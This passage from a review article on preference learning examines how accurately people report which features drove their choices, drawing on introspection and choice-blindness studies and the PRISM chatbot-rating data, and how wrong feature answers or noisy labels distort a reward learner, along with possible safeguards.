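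The study also gives a reason to distrust tests of personalisation that use simulated people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant from their profile. Its overall ranking of the four models nearly matched the participants' ranking. But even when it read a participant's real conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings predicted their first-ranked model 69% of the time.

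*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar gap when systems inferred a user's attributes from past conversations. People judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely preferred them. Many of the inferred attributes were also wrong or doubtful. Models overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

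People seem to prefer being asked. Participants in PRISM-X rated methods that rely on their explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics. When they saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. This doesn't establish whether the priorities people state predict the answers they rate highly.

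## How often people name the wrong feature

People can stand by their stated priorities and still be wrong about what drives their choices. How often this happens depends on the kind of mistake, and researchers need a different test for each kind. The table gives examples for the passenger choosing between two cars.

| Error | Example | How researchers can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a feature that had no influence | The passenger credits the smooth ride but would have picked the same car without it | Vary the feature at random and see whether choices change |
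| Leaving out a feature that had an influence | The passenger tends to pick whichever car came last and never mentions the order | Vary the order at random and compare its effect with the reasons people give |
| Naming a quality instead of the property behind it | The passenger says the car "felt safe", which it did because it kept to the right-hand lane | Measure both the property and the impression |
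| Inventing a reason for a choice they never made | The system mixes up the cars, and the passenger explains why the rejected one was better | Secretly swap the options after the choice |

A passenger who picks a car because it was last but credits its smooth ride makes two errors, leaving out the real influence and naming a false one. A passenger's report that a car felt safe may be true, but it is little help to a system that has a weight for lane position and none for safety.

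### Reasons that merely sound right

The best-known evidence against trusting the reasons people give comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The language models that recommended hotels also almost never mentioned the order of the list.

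Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that shoppers may have judged the pairs one after another from left to right, so position itself may not have caused their choices. Even so, the shoppers' reasons would be no more useful to a learner, because the stockings were identical and no difference in quality can have decided the choice. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

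People sometimes acknowledge an influence only when asked about it directly. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". This doubled the chance, from 10% to 20%, that they would later give a related word, such as naming Tide when asked for a detergent. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was well known or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. But for some words, many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected, so asking directly also produced false reports.

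False reports were common when Nisbett and Wilson suggested an influence that sounded reasonable. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and removed a passage about the baby's messy crib from some copies. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving people found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. They also had people watch a film next to a noisy power saw. Of these, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had not lowered the average for any rating. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that asking how a passage affected someone invites the answer that it did. A feature query has the same weakness, because people choose their answer from a list of respectable reasons.

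Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a decision by asking what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. They are therefore right only when the real influence is also the plausible one. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job application and judge the applicant. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had excellent grades, was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not read the application guessed how each fact would affect their own judgment.

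| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for others | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers correctly identified what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but did no better than chance for their other judgments. Their reports matched the observers' guesses throughout, which suggests that both groups relied on the same common beliefs.

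The experiment is weaker evidence about feature queries than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so one odd result can change it a lot. The researchers also averaged the reports before comparing them, which hides anything one reader knew about her own judgement that the others didn't. A preference learner needs that knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the real influences no better than their participants did.

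*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the philosophical objection that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of their decision, while introspection concerns the process of deciding. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't extend to feature queries, because "which feature decided your choice?" is a question about causes.

### People who knew their own weights

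More recent experiments support self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers estimated from these choices how heavily each person had weighed each attribute. Participants then reported on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each one. The researchers had told them to notice how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

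Earlier researchers assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, each with its own weight. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as using a single attribute or counting several attributes equally. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, which is the form used in most reward learning methods.

The table shows the average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices. The last column shows how well an observer guessed a participant's weights after seeing all of that person's choices. Observers earned more money for accurate guesses.

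| Choices | All participants | Without those who used one attribute | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same questions for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different questions for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

People knew their weights well, and better than observers who had seen the same choices. This finding contradicts the claim that people know no more about their own judgements than an outsider does. The result also surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and none predicted more than 0.80.

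About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and most of them could name it. Answering a feature query is a similar task, but these participants were reporting a habit formed over 100 choices, which is easier to notice than the reason for one choice. They also saw the attributes in a table. Morris and colleagues expect people to be less aware of attributes that are harder to see, as they would be in a video of two drives or in two pages of text.

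The comparison covered only the nine listed attributes, so it can't show whether people would have reported an influence outside the list, such as which home was on the left. The results are compatible with the stocking experiment because people can be good at reporting how they traded off visible, sensible attributes and still miss an influence that nobody would think of as a reason.

Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested many explanations, including reasoning ability, experience with the type of choice and people's own ratings of their self-insight. None reliably predicted who would be accurate, so a system couldn't use a short questionnaire to decide whose answers to trust.

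A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. The 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them, and guessing would produce about 11%. Twenty-seven choices are few for estimating nine weights; Morris and colleagues needed about 100, according to their simulations. But noise alone can't easily explain such a low figure, because if the choices identified the right attribute even half of the time, people with perfect self-knowledge would match about half of the time. Either the choices revealed almost nothing about individuals, or what people say matters in food has little to do with what they pick.

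### Explaining an option they had rejected

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test whether people would explain a choice they hadn't made. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed immediately in 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Counting people who said later that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

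Three independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of the swapped photographs and explanations of real choices. Some explanations of the swapped photographs mentioned features that only the face people had been handed had, so people must have made up those reasons on the spot. Others fitted only the face they had chosen. One person, for example, praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding.

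Wu ran the same kind of test on people doing annotators' work, in the study that also misled fifteen language models about their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a widely used training dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It didn't show the other answer or whether the displayed text had been answer A or answer B.

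In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), people wrote a justification without objecting, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information". Language models sorted all 200 justifications by the answer they matched, and Wu checked the results.

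| What the justification described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people invent reasons. Of the 111 justifications that clearly matched one of the answers, 62% matched the person's real choice, even though the wrong answer was on the screen. Some people may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since nine participants who never objected during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The clearest cases of invention are the justifications that drew on the swapped answer (21%).

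Even that figure doesn't measure how often ordinary annotations contain invented reasons, since annotation platforms don't normally swap answers. But it shows that people can write a convincing reason that they didn't use to choose. When people didn't notice a swap, their justifications were as long as the genuine ones and took as much time to write, so a developer couldn't find them by length or timing.

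Many of the workers' preferences may also have been weak. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when a coin toss would agree 50% of the time. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion, out of politeness or to avoid appearing ignorant, and argue that some annotations are of this kind. Someone who picked answer A more or less arbitrarily has no true reason to report, so any reason they give will be made up, with or without a swap.

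A person can miss a swap and still know how much each feature matters to them. Someone may know that they prefer short answers but forget which of two unfamiliar texts they clicked on. This is probably why choice blindness and the accurate reports in Morris and colleagues' experiments can both be real.

### What people said mattered and what they rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset, in which people asked chatbots their own questions. It compared what 1,396 of the participants had said was important in an AI answer with how they then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compared only answers to the same opening message from the same person, so differences between topics, or between strict and generous raters, could not distort the results.

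The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were proxies for qualities participants had rated in the survey. For example, the density of numbers and names was the proxy for "factual and informative". The survey had no question about the other five, which included length. The table shows how much a person's rating, on a scale from 1 to 100, changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature and the other features stayed the same.

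| Feature of the text | Related quality in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safe | +0.05 |

Length mattered most, although people weren't asked about it. The figures are associations, and longer answers usually contain more information, so people may not like length for its own sake. In later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model, the effect of length was still larger than that of relevance (1.84 points versus 1.12).

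Chen and colleagues then tested whether people's stated priorities predicted their weights. They let each person's weight on a quality depend on how important that person had called it:

$$\text{weight on quality } k = w_k + g_k\, s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the average weight across everyone, $s_k$ is how far the person rated quality $k$ above or below their own average, in standard deviations, and $g_k$ is how much the weight rises with the stated priority. If people reward what they say they value, $g_k$ should be positive.

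With the text features as measures, the average $g_k$ was 0.09 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead measured each model by how factual, safe, creative and so on other participants had found its answers, the average was 0.93. People who gave safety a high priority, for example, tended to give relatively high ratings to models that others found safe. A blend of all twelve text features, weighted to predict people's impressions, gave 0.42.

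When the researchers paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality, such as a priority for safety with a reputation for creativity, the average fell to −0.06, so the 0.93 didn't just reflect a general taste for good models. But it is less impressive than it looks, because reputations for different qualities were strongly correlated across the models, and people had rated only the answers they had chosen.

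Participants rated how important each quality had been to each choice. These ratings were almost unrelated to the matching text features (standardised association 0.03), but they were related to participants' own ratings of how well the answer had done on that quality (0.55). So when people said they had chosen an answer because it was factual, they usually did find it factual, but it did not have noticeably more numbers and names than the others.

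The 0.55 isn't proof of insight either, because people gave both ratings on the same occasion and a halo effect could have raised both. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how. Students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent was either warm or cold. Most who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Students who saw the cold version then said these traits had made them dislike him, although the experiment showed that the dislike had come first.

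**Requests about length.** Participants could also comment on each conversation. At least 7% asked for shorter answers at some point, and 24% for longer ones. These requests did predict how people rated length. People whose comments leaned one standard deviation further than average towards shorter answers had a weight on length 0.78 points lower. By extrapolation, a person who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a weight of roughly zero. Requests from earlier conversations also predicted later ratings.

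Once the researchers accounted for these requests, people's relative priorities among the seven survey qualities added no information about the weight on length. The link between the requests and that weight may be stronger than these figures suggest, because the researchers used keyword rules that found only about a fifth of the requests. About a quarter of the rules' matches were false alarms.

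Chen and colleagues also predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher in conversations they had set aside. A model trained on everyone's ratings, with no information about the individual, was right 65.8% of the time.

| Information added | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Priority sliders, applied to text features | −0.23 |
| Priority sliders, applied to models' reputations | +0.02 |
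| Reasons given in the person's other conversations | −0.17 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Written comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better model of the average person | +1.11 |

The sliders didn't help, but neither did the person's own ratings, so this test is too weak to show that stated priorities are worthless. People had a median of six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights. Weights estimated separately from two halves of each person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02.

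The estimated weight on length varied between people, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A system that could identify these people would serve them better, and their comments are a more promising way to find them than their priorities for "helpful" or "factual" answers.

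### Failures of self-knowledge and failures of measurement

Chen and colleagues' comparison of text features and reputations helps separate people's mistakes about their own preferences from problems of measurement. Participants' statements and ratings were the same in both tests, and only the researchers' measure of the qualities changed. The rise from 0.09 to 0.93 in the match between priorities and ratings therefore can't come from people knowing themselves better. Most of the apparent mismatch came from a poor measure of what people meant. Part of the rise may also come from averaging, since a reputation pools many people's impressions and is less noisy than a feature of one text.

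Naming a quality instead of the concrete property behind it is thus mostly a measurement problem. "Informative" may honestly describe what someone valued, and the mistake is to translate it into a count of numbers and names. People may also misjudge their own reasons, not realising that an answer seemed informative partly because it was long. In the PRISM data, longer answers seemed more factual, while answers with more numbers and names barely did.

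People who leave out the order of the options are failing to recognize what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson measured position exactly and asked about it directly, and people still denied that it had mattered. Better measurement of the listed features wouldn't fix this, because order isn't on the list and people don't think of it as a reason.

When someone appears to have named a feature that had no influence, either the person or the learner's estimate may be wrong. The readers of *Rabbit, Run* were wrong about what had moved them, although the question encouraged the mistake. But if a learner has only as many choices as Farber's participants made, or as many conversations as PRISM's participants had, it may wrongly conclude that a named feature had no influence.

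None of these experiments asked people to name the one feature most responsible for a choice they had just made, as Basu and colleagues asked their drivers to do. The evidence suggests that people would usually answer this question well when the options differ on a few visible features they understand, and badly when the real influence is something like the order or length of the options.

Even a consistent, honest answer can mislead if people understand a feature's name differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking each annotator again won't reveal the problem, because their answers will stay the same.

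## What a wrong answer does to the learner, and the safeguards

The harm from a wrong feature answer depends on how much the learner trusts it and on whether the person repeats the mistake. The worked example with two candidate passengers shows both effects. Suppose the real passenger cares mostly about speed and picks car A, which raises the learner's belief in the correct candidate to 0.54. When asked for the deciding feature, the passenger then says "distance" by mistake.

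### One wrong answer

With a coefficient of 4, a passenger who cares mostly about speed would name distance 4.5% of the time, and one who cares mostly about distance would name it 65% of the time. If the first passenger names distance, the answer therefore favours the wrong candidate by 14 to one, and the learner's belief in the right one drops from 0.54 to 0.08. The correct answer would have favoured the right candidate by less than five to one, so in this example one mistake outweighs one correct answer.

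The table repeats the calculation for other coefficients.

| Assumed coefficient for feature answers | Belief in the right passenger after "speed" | After "distance" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the answer) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

Basu and colleagues chose a cautious value, 2.5, which loses 0.07 of belief when the answer is right and saves 0.13 when it is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting rewards at any coefficient.

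With a coefficient of 4, the passenger would have to choose A in 17 more questions like the first to bring the belief back to 0.54. Two more rich queries with correct answers would raise it to 0.71. Alternatively, two comparisons that set speed directly against distance would bring it to 0.57. But the mistake makes the learner less likely to select such a comparison. Its expected information gain falls from 0.28 bits to 0.08 because the learner now predicts the answer more confidently, so questions about other features will score higher.

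### Mistakes that repeat

Further answers correct a slip only if most of them are right. Suppose the passenger sometimes wrongly names distance and otherwise names speed. With a coefficient of 4, the feature answers push the learner towards the wrong candidate in the long run once more than about 37% of them name distance. With a coefficient of 1, the limit is about half. A passenger who always names distance will mislead either learner, but five such answers at a coefficient of 1 do as much damage as one at a coefficient of 4.

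Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating the coefficient makes up for consistent errors. They simulated people who undervalued later rewards, people who gave too much weight to the most intense moments, and people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With demonstrations, an estimated coefficient led to better rewards than a default of 1 for the first two groups but made no difference for the third. Even where it helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

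Theorists have studied a related classification setting called discriminative feature feedback. The learner predicts a label and points to an earlier example as its explanation. If the two examples belong to different classes, the teacher names a feature that separates them. The original 2018 work assumed a teacher who never made mistakes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) let the teacher behave arbitrarily on some examples, called exceptions, and still limited how many wrong predictions the learner could make. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowered that limit, so that it grows in proportion to the number of exceptions instead of the square of that number. These guarantees hold even when the errors are systematic, but they are useful only if the errors are few. They concern labels, so they don't carry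 over directly to reward weights.

### False labels from swapped features

Peng and colleagues' method can turn one incomplete answer into several wrong training examples, because it swaps the features a person leaves out and keeps the preference. Suppose the true weights on two features are 1 and 2, and option A is better than option B by one unit on each. The person chooses A but mentions only the first feature.

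| Pair | A's advantage on feature 1 | A's advantage on feature 2 | A's lead under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| After the swap | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The learner records that the person prefers A in the second pair, although A is now worse by 1. Together, the two labels imply that feature 1 matters more than feature 2, when in fact feature 2 matters more.

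If one feature was omitted, the label on the pair with that feature swapped is false when the feature favoured the chosen option and contributed more than the named features did together. If the omitted feature favoured the rejected option, swapping it only increases the chosen option's lead. If several features were omitted, their combined contribution can make a label false even when none of them would alone. For example, suppose the named feature contributes 1 and two omitted features contribute 0.7 each, all in favour of the chosen option. Swapping either omitted feature alone leaves the chosen option ahead, but swapping both puts it behind by 0.4, so one of the three new labels is false.

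Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the person keeps leaving out the same feature, because each new set of swaps pulls that feature's weight towards zero again.

One extra question can check a whole set of swapped pairs. In the riskiest pair, every omitted feature that favoured the chosen option now favours the other, while the remaining features stay as they were. If the person still prefers the same option in that pair, and the reward is a weighted sum, all the other swapped labels are right too. With five omitted features, one answer would check 31 labels. Peng and colleagues already ask people which option is better on each feature, so they could tell which features to swap, but they did not test this check.

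### A reason the learner has no feature for

The passenger who chose a car to avoid a flooded street, but had to name distance from traffic as the reason, gave the best answer available, though it was wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. An ordinary learner would look for the weights that best explain the push, even if they explain it badly.

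Bobu and colleagues had a robot estimate the rationality coefficient along with the weights when learning from demonstrations and physical corrections. If no weighting explains the person's behaviour well, the estimated coefficient is low for every weighting, and the robot learns little from that behaviour.

The same idea would work for some feature answers. Suppose the learner in the driving example considers two coefficients equally likely, 4 and 0, where 0 means a random answer. Neither candidate passenger is likely to name smoothness, so that answer raises the probability of a random reply from 50% to 77%. The answer "distance" raises it only to 51%, because a passenger who cares about distance would be likely to give it. The learner would therefore miss the passenger who was avoiding the flood. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can look like slight noise, and that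 the robot may need much more input before every listed explanation fails.

### Experiments with corrupted answers

Few experiments deliberately give a learner wrong feature answers, and the driving simulations tested only random ones. The nearest recent test is *Masked IRL*, in which a language model labeled which parts of the robot's surroundings mattered, sometimes incorrectly. On a real robot arm, the method with perfect labels lost 59.4% less reward than a learner without relevance labels. With the language model's labels, it lost 44.8% less, so the labeling errors removed about a quarter of the improvement.

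More researchers have corrupted the choices themselves. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. Swapping 16.3% of the pairs halved the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers for an 86-million-parameter model. For a two-billion-parameter model, it took 32.6%. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell only slightly. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

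The halved margin is less serious than it sounds, because random label swaps weaken a preference without reversing it as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. For example, if 80% of people prefer one answer to another and 30% of the labels are swapped at random, 62% of the labels will still favour that answer. A well-fitted model should shrink the answer's lead from 1.39 to 0.49 in log-odds but keep the same order.

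Wu's other measurements are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the model disagreed with the clean model about the winner on 11% of test pairs. With 30% swapped, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss both changes.

Errors on close pairs did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model picked a different winner on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps affected the pairs with the largest margins. People are probably most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so swapping a random 30% may understate the harm.

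Wu swapped choices, not named features, so 16% to 33% isn't a safe limit for wrong feature answers. A swapped choice marks the worse option as better, whereas a wrong feature answer can follow a correct choice and still credit the wrong weight.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also studied errors that follow a pattern. They simulated a teacher comparing the movements of walking and running robots, then flipped 10% to 40% of the teacher's labels. Some flips were random, and others depended on features of the movements, such as how similar they were or how much force the joints used. RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, did much worse with some of the patterned errors, and learners with no filter beat it in most settings. In the walking task, though, errors tied to joint force were easier to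 filter than random ones. Filters built for random mistakes therefore need to be tested on the mistakes people actually make.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table compares the safeguards against three kinds of wrong feature answer.

| Safeguard | A single slip | The same wrong feature every time | A reason missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give feature answers less weight | Limits the damage | Delays the damage | Delays the damage |
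| Offer "I don't know" | Helps if the person feels unsure | Little help | Helps if the person feels unsure |
| Offer "none of these" | Little help | Little help | Helps if the person knows the reason |
| Require the named feature to favour the chosen option | Catches some | Catches some | Catches some |
| Test the answer with a later comparison | Corrects it | Corrects it | Shows that the named feature is wrong |
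| Ask about concrete properties | Little help | Helps if the cause is a vague word | Little help |

**Less weight.** A lower coefficient also loses information from correct answers. An alternative is to keep the coefficient high but assume that a fixed share of answers is random, which limits how much any single answer can count. In the driving example, with a coefficient of 8 and 10% random answers, the wrong answer leaves the belief in the right passenger at 0.05 instead of 0.003, while the right answer still raises it to 0.91. For swapped features, the equivalent is to give the new pairs less weight than the original pair, so that they don't completely cancel what the original showed about the omitted feature.

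Letting people skip a question improved learning in Basu and colleagues' simulations, as long as the learner did not plan for skips. A "none of these" option also shows the designer when the list of features is incomplete. Neither option helps when people don't know that they are wrong. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right would have had no reason to choose "none of these", because they believed they had judged the quality.

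The system can check whether the named feature favors the chosen car. This catches a passenger who picks A and names smoothness. The system can then ask again, which may also reveal that the passenger picked the wrong car. The check doesn't catch the mistake in the worked example, because A was better on distance as well as speed. It also requires knowing whether the passenger prefers more or less of each feature.

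Later comparisons are the only safeguard in the table that can correct a confident, consistent mistake. The system shows the person two options that differ mainly on the named feature and its closest rival, then checks whether their choice fits their answer. It should test a few answers this way even when the test seems unnecessary, because a wrong answer makes the test look less useful than it is. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, later comparisons also made up for a robot's own wrong diagnoses.

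*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of reward models in a similar way. A language model named a property that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. The researchers then added the property to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Properties named by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. If each edit moved the score in the expected direction half the time by chance, about 25% would pass. Some failures may have come from edits that also changed other things. After training on the results of such tests, smaller models named properties that passed 38% to 48% of the time. These tests checked explanations of a model's scores, but a system could just as easily show a person the edited answers.

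**Concrete properties.** He and colleagues asked for properties specific enough to add or remove, such as a particular behaviour in the answer. "It gives a worked example" is specific enough, unlike "it is helpful". Concrete wording makes an answer testable and reduces the chance that two people mean different things by it. But it can also suggest a reason the person hadn't thought of, as the question about the Updike passage did. A system can reduce that risk by first asking for the reason in the person's own words, then offering concrete versions of it to choose from.
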